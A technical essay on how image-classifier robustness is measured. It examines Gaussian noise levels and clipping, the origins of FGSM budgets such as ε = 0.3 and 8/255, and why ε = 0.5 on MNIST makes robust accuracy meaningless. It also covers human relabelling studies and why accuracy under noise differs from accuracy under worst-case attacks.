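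These lengths are for noise before clipping. For a pixel at 0 or 1, clipping removes half of the expected squared noise. If all 784 pixels were at 0 or 1, the length at σ = 100/255 would fall by a factor of √2, from 11.0 to about 7.8. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes lose less. On CIFAR10 at σ = 20/255, a mid-grey pixel is more than six standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so clipping affects only very dark and very bright pixels.

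Researchers differ in whether they clip and what they clip. Dabov and colleagues leave the noisy image unclipped, while the code in YAMLE clips it to [0,1]. Luo and colleagues clip the noise itself to ±2σ before adding it, which reduces its L2 norm by about 4%. The ImageNet-C images that Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute are also lightly compressed as JPEGs, which alters the noise a little more.

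Yan and colleagues don't mention clipping, so anyone reproducing their experiment has to guess whether to clip. At σ = 100, the noise has a length of 11.0 without clipping and about 7.8 with it, which is the length of unclipped noise at σ = 71. The difference could be important, because the CNN's accuracy fell by 29 points between σ = 75 and σ = 100. Clipping also shifts the average brightness, however, so it isn't equivalent to lowering σ.

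### Normalisation and variance errors

Noise added after normalisation is smaller on the original pixel scale, as is an FGSM step. On MNIST, noise with σ = 100/255 ≈ 0.39 in normalised units has a σ of only 0.39 × 0.3081 ≈ 0.12 on the [0,1] pixel scale, or about 31/255. A test labelled σ = 100/255 would then be weaker than the weakest MNIST noise in the neural ODE study. This mistake is hard to spot because the accuracies still look plausible. Adding noise with σ = 100 to pixels between 0 and 1 is easier to spot because it reduces any network to guessing.

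Clipping a normalised MNIST image to [0,1] removes more than two thirds of its contrast, even without noise. Normalised values run from −0.42 for background to 2.82 for full ink, so clipping raises the background to the equivalent of a pixel value of 0.13 and lowers full ink to 0.44. The safe order is to add the noise to pixels in [0,1], clip to [0,1] and then normalise.

Papers also confuse σ with the variance, σ². Because σ² is smaller than σ when σ is below 1, reading a standard deviation as a variance makes the noise seem stronger than it was. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes ImageNet-C noise with "variance equal to 0.26", but in the benchmark code 0.26 is the standard deviation at severity 4. Someone who took the description literally would use σ = √0.26 ≈ 0.51, about twice the intended noise.

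In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) tested MNIST and CIFAR10 networks with noise at a stated variance of up to 0.05. They also call σ "the variance", so 0.05 could be the standard deviation instead. σ would be 0.22 (57/255) if 0.05 is the variance and 0.05 (13/255) if it is the standard deviation. The first reading is more likely because their lowest level is 0.001, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, would be practically invisible.

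### Why a digit survives σ = 100/255

On MNIST, ink and background differ by 1, so they can be separated by calling every pixel above 0.5 ink and the rest background. Noise at σ = 100/255 makes this rule wrong for about 10% of black and white pixels, with or without clipping. The share is 4.5% at σ = 75/255 and 0.5% at σ = 50/255. A digit with a tenth of its pixels flipped is still easy to read, because its strokes are usually a few pixels wide and there are only ten possible digits.

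Networks can also recognise these digits if they are trained on noisy images. With such training, Yan and colleagues' CNN classified 98.7% of the digits correctly at σ = 100, and their ODENet 99.4%. The digits are therefore still recognisable at this noise level, and the CNN scored only 56.4% after training on clean images because that training included no noise. Adding noise to the training also shrinks ODENet's lead over the CNN from 16.8 percentage points to 0.7.

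In a photograph, the parts that identify an object may differ from their surroundings by only 0.1. Averaging k pixel values divides the noise by √k, so a difference of 0.1 averaged over 100 values is as clear as a difference of 1 in one MNIST pixel. If the difference appears equally in all three colours, those 100 values come from about 33 pixels, a patch of roughly 6 × 6. An ear or a wheel in a CIFAR10 image is often smaller than that, so noise at σ = 100/255 hides it, but the outline of a large object against a plain sky may still be visible.

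Cavey and colleagues judged that a variance of 0.10, or σ ≈ 81/255, was an unusually large amount of noise for a CIFAR10 image. A σ of 100/255 is larger still, with a variance of 0.15. But an image that looks bad to a person can still contain enough information for a network to classify it. A CIFAR10 network that Cavey and colleagues fine-tuned on noisy images kept about 85% accuracy at a variance of 0.05. People also do well with noisy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Dodge and Karam's finding that human vision is more robust than convolutional networks, even those trained on Gaussian noise or blur.

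How easily a person can read a noisy image is a poor guide to how well a network trained on clean images will classify it. At a variance of 0.05, the clean-trained MNIST network of Cavey and colleagues scored about 18% and their CIFAR10 network about 63%, although the digits should be easier to read at that level. They attribute this to MNIST's uniform background, where even slight changes stand out. The CNN in the neural ODE study scored above 85% on MNIST at σ = 75. Two ordinary convolutional networks thus differ by well over 60 points on MNIST at similar noise levels. That gap is several times ODENet's largest lead over the CNN under noise, and it is even larger if 0.05 was the standard deviation. Details of training and preprocessing evidently have a large effect on accuracy under noise, so a comparison of architectures has to keep them fixed.

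### Accuracy curves that cross

A single σ gives one point on each network's accuracy curve, and the order of two networks can change along the curve. The CIFAR10 networks of Cavey and colleagues are an example:

| Training | No noise | Noise variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 86.9% | about 63% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy images | about 85% | about 85% |

The clean-trained network is slightly more accurate without noise and far less accurate at the strongest noise level, so the curves cross somewhere in between. Testing with only very weak noise could therefore rank these networks in the opposite order from testing with only strong noise.

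The noise level used in training also matters. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) discusses a 2018 study in which training on a fixed set of corruptions did not make networks generally robust to other corruptions, and notes that that study used much higher noise severities. A negative result at one severity may not hold at another.

Hendrycks and Dietterich test five severities because the same kind of noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. For each corruption c they add up a network's error rates E over the severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline:

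$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

This makes it harder to pick a favourable σ, but the sum can still hide a crossing, and it mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. Averaged over all 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage, the score improves from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the newer ResNet-50. Subtracting each network's clean error first removes this improvement, and robustness seems to decline slightly from AlexNet to ResNet. A plot of accuracy against σ that starts at σ = 0 shows both the clean accuracy and any crossing.

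Even a full curve covers only one kind of noise. Mu and Gilmer tested six MNIST models under shot noise, which simulates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Under shot noise, a convolutional network trained on adversarial examples had the highest accuracy of the six (98.38%), and ABS, a classifier based on a generative model, had the lowest (97.34%). Under impulse noise their positions were reversed, with ABS highest at 97.10% and the adversarially trained network lowest at 50.26%. This is probably because shot noise grows with brightness and so leaves a black background black, whereas impulse noise adds white specks to it. Clipped Gaussian noise also brightens the background, so on MNIST it is probably more like impulse noise than shot noise.

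## How the size of the FGSM perturbation is chosen, and why ε = 0.5 is too large

The usual FGSM sizes come from a few early papers on adversarial examples, which briefly explained their choices. Later papers have often just copied the numbers. For example, *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR10, and its experimental setup gives no reason for either.

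### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of the data. An 8-bit image cannot record brightness differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. They therefore used ε = 0.007 for GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs. This is about one grey level in the network's input units.

Their MNIST value, ε = 0.25, is about 64 grey levels, so it needed a different justification. They argued in a footnote that because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, a classifier should handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5", which is the width of the interval from −0.25 to +0.25. They added that people can read the perturbed images without difficulty.

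For CIFAR10 they used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Raw CIFAR10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the [0,1] scale, so if the preprocessing only rescaled the values, this ε would be about 0.05, or 13/255, on that scale.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | Softmax classifier (linear) | 99.9% |
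| MNIST | 0.25 | Maxout network | 89.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.1, preprocessed units | Convolutional maxout network | 87.15% |
| ImageNet | 0.007 | GoogLeNet | one example image, no rate |

By 2016, ε = 0.3 was in use on MNIST. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on a classifier that the company MetaMind ran online. The attackers could not see inside the classifier, so they computed FGSM images on a substitute network. At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of these images, and the paper describes the perturbation as "not affecting human recognition". It also notes that a larger ε fools the classifier more often but makes the perturbation easier for people to notice.

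The same paper tested traffic signs with ε from 0.01 to 0.5, so 0.5 has a precedent too. But those images had been divided by their standard deviation. Pixel values in [0,1] cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so if the attack worked in the same units, ε = 0.5 changed each pixel by at most 0.25 on the [0,1] scale.

Mądry and colleagues then used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR10 in the paper that established PGD training. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity" between images, but they didn't derive either number from a measurement. At these sizes, FGSM cut the accuracy of their ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, and that of their larger CIFAR10 network from 95.2% to 32.7%. Adversarial training could recover much of the lost accuracy, so the perturbations were large enough to reveal a weakness but small enough to leave room for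 progress. Comparing a new model with theirs requires the same values, which is a good reason to keep them even though the original justification was weak.

Researchers can also choose ε from trial runs, as some seem to do for noise. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets ε separately for each model so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. This works well for the paper's purpose, which was to compare several attacks on one model. It can't rank models by accuracy, because each model gets a different ε and they all end up near 50%.

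### Why MNIST gets a budget about ten times larger

Suppose an MNIST image contains only black (0) background pixels and white (1) ink pixels. With ε = 0.3, an attack can raise background pixels to at most 0.3 and reduce ink pixels to no less than 0.7. A classifier that first thresholds each pixel at 0.5 therefore recovers the original image exactly. This works for any ε below 0.5.

Thresholding at 0.5 doesn't protect the grey pixels along the edges of strokes, because an attack can push a pixel across the threshold if its value is within ε of 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the attack can flip pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8. At ε = 0.49, it can flip all pixels except those that are almost pure black or white. Thresholding therefore limits the attack to the edges of strokes, but less strictly as ε approaches 0.5.

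A network can learn this thresholding through adversarial training alone. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, so it outputs zero for every pixel below β/α. If that threshold is above 0.3, a black pixel still gives zero after any change of up to 0.3. The network's accuracy also dropped sharply once ε went slightly past 0.3, as we would expect if training had set the thresholds for that limit. But when they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so thresholding is only part of what the robust network learned.

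Thresholding a CIFAR10 image at 0.5 destroys most of the picture, because many of the differences that matter are between mid-range brightness values. An attack can remove any brightness difference of up to 2ε by raising the darker side and lowering the brighter side, each by ε. That limit is about 0.06 at ε = 8/255. At ε = 0.3 it would be 0.6, enough to erase the contrast between most objects and their backgrounds. On MNIST, ε = 0.3 still leaves a difference of 0.4 between ink and background.

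Carlini and colleagues similarly compare the two datasets by eye. People can often still read MNIST digits under noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but noise of up to 0.2 makes most CIFAR10 images completely unrecognisable. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify the perturbation size they choose.

### Half the distance between classes

The data also set an upper limit on ε. Take two images x and x′ from different classes, and let D be their ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference at any single pixel. The image halfway between them, m = (x + x′)/2, differs from each by at most D/2 at any pixel. If ε is at least D/2, an attack can turn either image into m. The classifier gives m one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals, so no classifier can be robust on both.

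In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances by finding each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes.

| Dataset | Common ε | Smallest distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
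| SVHN | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |

Yang and colleagues left out three faulty SVHN images, including a picture that appears twice with different labels. The smallest distances between test and training images are slightly larger than those between training images, at 0.812 for MNIST and 0.220 for CIFAR10. Yang and colleagues take 0.1 as the typical MNIST budget, which is much further below the half-distance of 0.369 than 0.3 is. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) compares that half-distance with 0.3. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 80% of the half-distance, while the CIFAR10 budget is about 30% of the half-distance for that dataset.

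Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists if the perturbation is smaller than half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Their classifier assigns an image to the class of the closest example. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and an attack moves an image of class y by ε < r. The moved image is within ε of class y and at least 2r − ε, which is more than ε, from every other class, so it is still classified as y. Building this classifier requires having the test images in advance, so the proof shows only that the labels are consistent at that perturbation size, not that training can find such a classifier.

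On MNIST, an ε just above 0.369 makes only the closest pair of images conflict. Other images are farther apart, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) lists separations between 0.737 and 0.988 for the training set. Half of the largest value is 0.494, and half the distance between two images can never exceed 0.5, because two pixels in [0,1] differ by at most 1. At ε = 0.5, every image therefore conflicts with every image of every other class.

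### The grey image

All of these conflicts at ε = 0.5 come from a single image g, the uniform grey one whose pixels are all 0.5.

For any image x with pixels in [0,1], each pixel satisfies |x_i − 0.5| ≤ 0.5. The grey image is therefore inside the ε = 0.5 box around every image in the dataset. A classifier f gives g one label, which we can call c. Every test image whose correct label is not c then has an error in its box, namely g, and scores zero in the definition of robust accuracy. Only images of class c can still count as robust, so

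$$R(0.5) \le \pi_c \le \max_k \pi_k ,$$

where π_k is the share of test images in class k. The largest class in the MNIST test set is the digit 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 11.35% at ε = 0.5. The CIFAR10 test set has 1,000 images per class, and the limit there is 10%. Both limits also hold for every larger ε.

Some classifiers draw their answer at random, for example because they add noise to the image first. For these, the natural definition of an image's score is the lowest probability of a correct answer anywhere in its box. Let q_k be the probability that the classifier answers k when it sees g. An image of class k then scores at most q_k, and averaging over the test set gives

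$$R(0.5) \le \sum_k \pi_k\, q_k \le \max_k \pi_k .$$

The last step holds because the probabilities q_k add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the class shares. Choosing answers at random therefore does not raise the limit. A classifier that picks each of the ten digits with equal probability gets exactly 10% accuracy on the grey image.

The proof assumes that attacked pixels can take any value in [0,1], as they normally can in FGSM and PGD. If an attack had to produce an 8-bit image, ε = 0.5 would be slightly too small for the proof, because 0 could rise only to 127 and 255 could fall only to 128, leaving no grey level that both could reach. At ε = 128/255, about 0.502, the proof also works for 8-bit images.

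This limit was known before the neural ODE studies. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to question a published accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues repeated the argument for ε = 0.5.

### A neural ODE with 97.48% accuracy at ε = 0.5

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, compared a neural ODE with ResNet50, a standard residual network. Their MNIST accuracies, in percent, were:

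| Network | Attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | FGSM | 25.20 | 10.95 | 9.80 | 9.75 |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | FGSM | 97.50 | 97.46 | 97.52 | 97.48 |
| Neural ODE | PGD | 93.62 | 90.55 | 84.64 | 75.23 |

They concluded that neural ODEs are naturally robust, even more so than networks with adversarial training. But robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is at most 11.35%, so perturbations of up to this size can leave the network wrong on at least 8,865 of the 10,000 test images. FGSM left the neural ODE wrong on 252 images, less than 3% of that number, and some of those were wrong before the attack. PGD left it wrong on 2,477, or 28%. Replacing every image with the same blank grey one would have been a far stronger attack, leaving it wrong on at least 8,865. The accuracies of 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under PGD therefore reflect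 how badly the attacks failed and give no information about the network's robustness.

FGSM's results also change too little as ε grows. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the neural ODE's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, or two images, and accuracy rose slightly between 0.3 and 0.4. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that a larger perturbation budget always makes an attack more successful, and they treat any decrease in success as a sign that the attack is flawed. The true robust accuracy must fall to 11.35% or less by ε = 0.5, but accuracy under FGSM stays at 97.5%, so it cannot be tracking robust accuracy. The likely cause is that this network's gradients give FGSM poor directions.

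PGD was also limited by how far its steps could move each pixel. Chu and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01, the settings that Mądry and colleagues had used for ε = 0.3. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 from its random starting point. At ε = 0.5, about 60% of pure black and white pixels start more than 0.4 away from grey, so this attack could not have reached the grey image even with perfect gradients.

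The grey-image argument does not apply to CIFAR10 because the budgets were too small, but FGSM shows the same pattern there. The neural ODE's accuracy under FGSM was 60.70% at 8/255 and 60.67% at 20/255. PGD lowered its accuracy at 20/255 to 49.53%, so FGSM missed errors on at least 1,100 images. Without an attack, the neural ODE's accuracy was only 69.94%, compared with 89.60% for ResNet50.

The flat accuracy at ε = 0.5 also casts doubt on the results for smaller perturbations. If FGSM misses at least 97% of the vulnerable images on this network at 0.5, it probably misses many at 0.3 as well. An accuracy of 97.46% at ε = 0.3 is still possible, and adversarially trained networks come close to it under FGSM.

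*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applied the same kind of check to a defence called AI-Guardian. On MNIST, AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, had succeeded 20% of the time at ε = 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at ε = 1.0. At ε = 1.0 an attacker can replace any image with any other, so success should be close to certain. An attack designed for AI-Guardian then reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.25.

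### FGSM-0.5 as a stress test

A researcher could reply that FGSM-0.5 is meant to compare how well networks classify severely disturbed images, as noise with σ = 100/255 does, and not to measure robust accuracy. This reply has some merit, because FGSM does not usually produce the grey image. At ε = 0.5, after clipping, each black pixel ends up at 0 or 0.5 and each white pixel at 0.5 or 1. If the signs of the perturbation were random, the background would average 0.25 and the ink 0.75, and the digit would still be easy to read. A network can therefore classify FGSM-0.5 images well without contradicting the proof.

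FGSM computes the signs of the perturbation from the network under test, so each network is tested on different images. The perturbation targets a network's weaknesses if its gradients are informative, but is closer to random noise if they aren't. A network with uninformative gradients may therefore score higher because it handles perturbations better or because its test was easier, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem, because its distribution is the same for every network.

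Using the same FGSM images for all the networks would make the test fairer. Chu and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on CIFAR10, attacking eleven versions of a residual network with images computed on another network. They used ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The two larger values exceed the level at which Carlini and colleagues find most CIFAR10 images unrecognisable, so low accuracy on those images is weak evidence that a network lacks robustness.

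Low scores at ε = 0.5 on MNIST are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When FGSM raises the background pixels and lowers the ink pixels, it erases the digit, so no answer is right. ODENet's 14.3% in Yan and colleagues' test is above the 11.35% limit, so even at this ε FGSM failed to find some errors.

Running FGSM at ε = 0.5 is useful for checking whether the attack works. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If accuracy is still above that level at ε = 0.5, the attack isn't working on that network, and its results at smaller budgets are also suspect.

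### Human readers on MNIST

Robust accuracy only makes sense if the correct label stays the same throughout the box. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by altering digits to change how people, rather than networks, classify them. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program searched the dataset for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original towards it as far as ε permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

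Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

All readers gave the same label to 98 of the 100 untouched digits. A patient person with an image editor can therefore turn most digits into a different digit at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.3, this is possible for at least a fifth of them, although the 21% figure comes from only 100 digits and is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

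Whether a perturbed digit stays legible depends on how the perturbation is chosen. Most perturbations in the box look like noise and leave the digit legible, but a few look like strokes of another digit. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues, who found perturbed digits easy to read, and Carlini and colleagues, who say the same about noise of 0.3. A robust classifier, however, has to keep its original answer for every perturbation in the box, including those for which a person would change the label.

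Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images their program made at that ε, the model gave the original test label for 96% but agreed with the human readers on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label for images that people now read as another digit.

The same thing must happen at ε = 0.3. The certified MNIST model has a verified accuracy of 93.32% at that perturbation size, so it could change its answer on at most 6.68% of the test images. If 21% of the test images can be turned into a different digit within the same ε, the model must keep the old label on at least 14% of all test images after the digit has changed.

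Changed labels can even reverse a ranking. On the program-made images whose label had changed at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 never did. These images were deliberately selected to be difficult, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary network is better overall. But small differences between high robustness scores at ε = 0.3 are hard to interpret, because the higher score may come partly from images where a good classifier should change its answer.

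### Human readers on CIFAR10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether a perturbation of 8/255 is small enough to keep CIFAR10 images recognizable in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so 2,629 attacked images fooled it. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer showed their original class clearly enough.

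In 39% of the 727 images, the network and most of the human readers chose the same wrong class, so the attack had made the image look like that class. The remaining images showed no clear object.

If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the 727 invalid images raises this estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. To get a perfect score on the usual benchmark, a network would therefore have to correctly label images that people can no longer recognize.

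The estimate of 7% could be off in either direction. There were only three human readers, all from the team that ran the study, and some of the 2,629 pictures are hard to classify even without an attack. People did about 25% better on the clean versions but still made mistakes. But AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, not the readers. An attack aimed at people, like the one on MNIST, might change more labels, including some among the 7,371 images that the network got right.

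Larger CIFAR10 budgets are harder to justify. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could gradually turn an image of one class into an image of another. Some defences nevertheless aim for robustness at 32/255, and Chu and colleagues tested one attack at up to 50/255. At 8/255, most images still belong to their original class, so differences of several points between networks can be meaningful.

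## What accuracy under Gaussian noise says about worst-case attacks

A network can classify very noisy images almost perfectly and still have no robust accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained a second set of networks on clean images together with noisy copies, choosing σ at random from 50, 75 and 100 for MNIST. They attacked these networks with PGD as well as FGSM:

| MNIST test | CNN | ODENet |
|---|---|---|
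| Noise, σ = 100 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 99.4 ± 0.1 |
| FGSM-0.3 | 54.2 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 1.1 |
| PGD-0.2 | 32.9 ± 3.7 | 64.7 ± 1.8 |
| PGD-0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.0 ± 0.2 |

Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the CNN's robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is zero to the precision reported. The PGD perturbations are similar in length to the noise but differ in direction. A perturbation in the ε = 0.3 box has an ℓ2 length of at most 8.4, while the noise has a length of 11.0 before clipping and roughly 7.8 after it.

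ODENet leads in every row, but its 13.0% is also only an upper bound. The other two datasets show the same contrast between noise and PGD. On SVHN, the CNN scored 90.6% under noise and 14.0% under PGD-5/255, and ODENet scored 95.1% and 27.2%. On ImgNet10, both designs scored 92.6% under noise, but only 11.2% and 12.3% under PGD-5/255.

Training on noise raised the MNIST CNN's accuracy under FGSM-0.3 from 24.0% to 54.2%. The study has no PGD results for the same networks trained only on clean images, so it can't show how much of this gain would remain under a stronger attack. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (Chernyak, Raj and colleagues, 2021) makes that comparison on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255. Its notation suggests that the training noise had σ = 16/255.

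| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.79% | 46.38% | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| Noisy | 96.11% | 58.41% | 2.78% | 0.57% |
| Clean and noisy | 95.00% | 62.00% | 25.54% | 20.30% |

Training on noisy images alone added 12 points of accuracy under FGSM but only half a point under 100-step PGD. Combining clean and noisy images did much better, although accuracy was still falling as PGD took more steps. These three rows seem to come from single networks. Chernyak and colleagues trained five networks with their own method, which uses a fixed set of random perturbations, and accuracy under 100-step PGD had a standard deviation of 11 points. The 20.30% could therefore change a lot with another seed.

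### A linear classifier under noise and under attack

A two-class linear classifier shows why noise and attacks give such different results. It computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Suppose it classifies an image correctly with a positive score m, called the margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it causes an error if it lowers the score by more than m.

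An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Gaussian noise changes the score by σ(w·z), which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Ignoring clipping, we therefore have

$$\text{attack succeeds if } \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 > m, \qquad P(\text{error under noise}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

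where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

An MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels. If each pixel has a weight of 1/28, then ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 28. With m = 1, noise at σ = 100/255 causes an error with probability Φ(−2.55), or about 0.5%, while an attack with ε = 0.036, about nine grey levels, always succeeds because 0.036 × 28 is just over 1.

The difference arises because random changes mostly cancel. If 784 equal changes have random signs, they add up to about √784 = 28 times one change, but if they all push the score the same way, they add up to 784 times one change. Random changes of ±0.036 would fool this classifier only if at least 781 of the 784 happened to push the score toward the wrong class.

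Noise can also rank two linear classifiers in the wrong order. Let classifier A be the one above, and let classifier B use only 16 pixels, each with a weight of 0.25, and have a slightly smaller margin:

| Classifier | Pixels used | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₁ | m | Errors at σ = 100/255 | ε that fools it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 784 | 1 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.036 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.225 |

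A makes half as many errors as B under noise, but B withstands an ε six times as large. The noise result depends on the weights only through ‖w‖₂, so it doesn't show how they are spread over the pixels, which strongly affects the ℓ∞ result. Noise does rank A and B correctly by ℓ2 distance, since the shortest change that fools a linear classifier has length m/‖w‖₂, which is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B.

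### Random noise must be about √d times longer

For classifier A, the shortest adversarial change has length 1 and the noise has length 11, yet 99.5% of noisy images are classified correctly. Only the part of the noise that points along w changes the score, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of pixel values, d. The full length of the noise, σ√d, grows with d, so most of the noise in a large image doesn't affect the score.

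Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) generalized this in *Robustness of classifiers*. They move the image in a random direction until the label changes, and compare the distance travelled with the length of the shortest adversarial change. A random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d along w, so the image has to travel about √d times as far, which is about 28 times for MNIST and 55 times for CIFAR10. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a similar result for the length at which Gaussian noise changes the label in a given share of draws.

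The ratio of the noise's length to that of the shortest adversarial change grows in proportion to √d, and the exact factor depends on the error rate. For a linear classifier that errs on 1% of the noise draws, the ratio is √d/2.33, or 12 on MNIST.

This result holds for every linear classifier when the noise is Gaussian, independent across pixels, and equally strong in each pixel. For other kinds of noise, the weights must meet a further condition. For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ box, Franceschi and colleagues found that the factor is about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 28 for classifier A, 4 for classifier B, and 1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel.

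For neural networks, the results in both papers also require the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, to be nearly flat close to the image. For a single random direction on MNIST, Fawzi and colleagues' proof requires the boundary between two classes to have a radius of curvature at least 3,920 times the image's distance from it. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so they supported this condition with plots of slices through the boundary, which looked nearly flat.

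In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, they tested a case between noise and a full attack by searching for the shortest adversarial change within a random subspace, meaning all combinations of a few random directions. For an image with d input values and a subspace of k directions, the theory predicts a change √(d/k) times as long as the shortest one overall. For k = d/100 the predicted factor is 10, and the measured factor averaged 10.5 on MNIST and 11.0 on CIFAR10. An attacker limited to about eight random directions in an MNIST image therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one, so even a little searching makes a perturbation far more effective than pure noise.

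### The argument that noise errors predict adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, see a much closer connection, and treat noise errors and adversarial examples as two symptoms of the same problem. They consider the error set E, which contains every input the network misclassifies. Accuracy under noise depends on how often the noisy image lands in E, and adversarial robustness depends on how far the original image is from the nearest point of E.

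For a linear classifier the connection is exact. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image x₀ is misclassified, solving the error formula for the distance gives

$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. Noise at this level on CIFAR10 has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. If the weights are equal in size, an ℓ∞ change of 0.0042, about one grey level, reaches that error.

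This is the same geometry as in the √d result. Fawzi and colleagues emphasize that an image can withstand a lot of noise even if it is very close to the boundary, while Ford and colleagues infer how close it is from the error rate under noise. If their formula held for neural networks, we could use noise to rank networks by ℓ2 robustness, although we would have to measure the error rate for each image.

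They tested the formula on CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to 2.33σ, the value predicted for a linear model. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest error. This is good evidence that the two kinds of robustness are related, and it explains why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary images.

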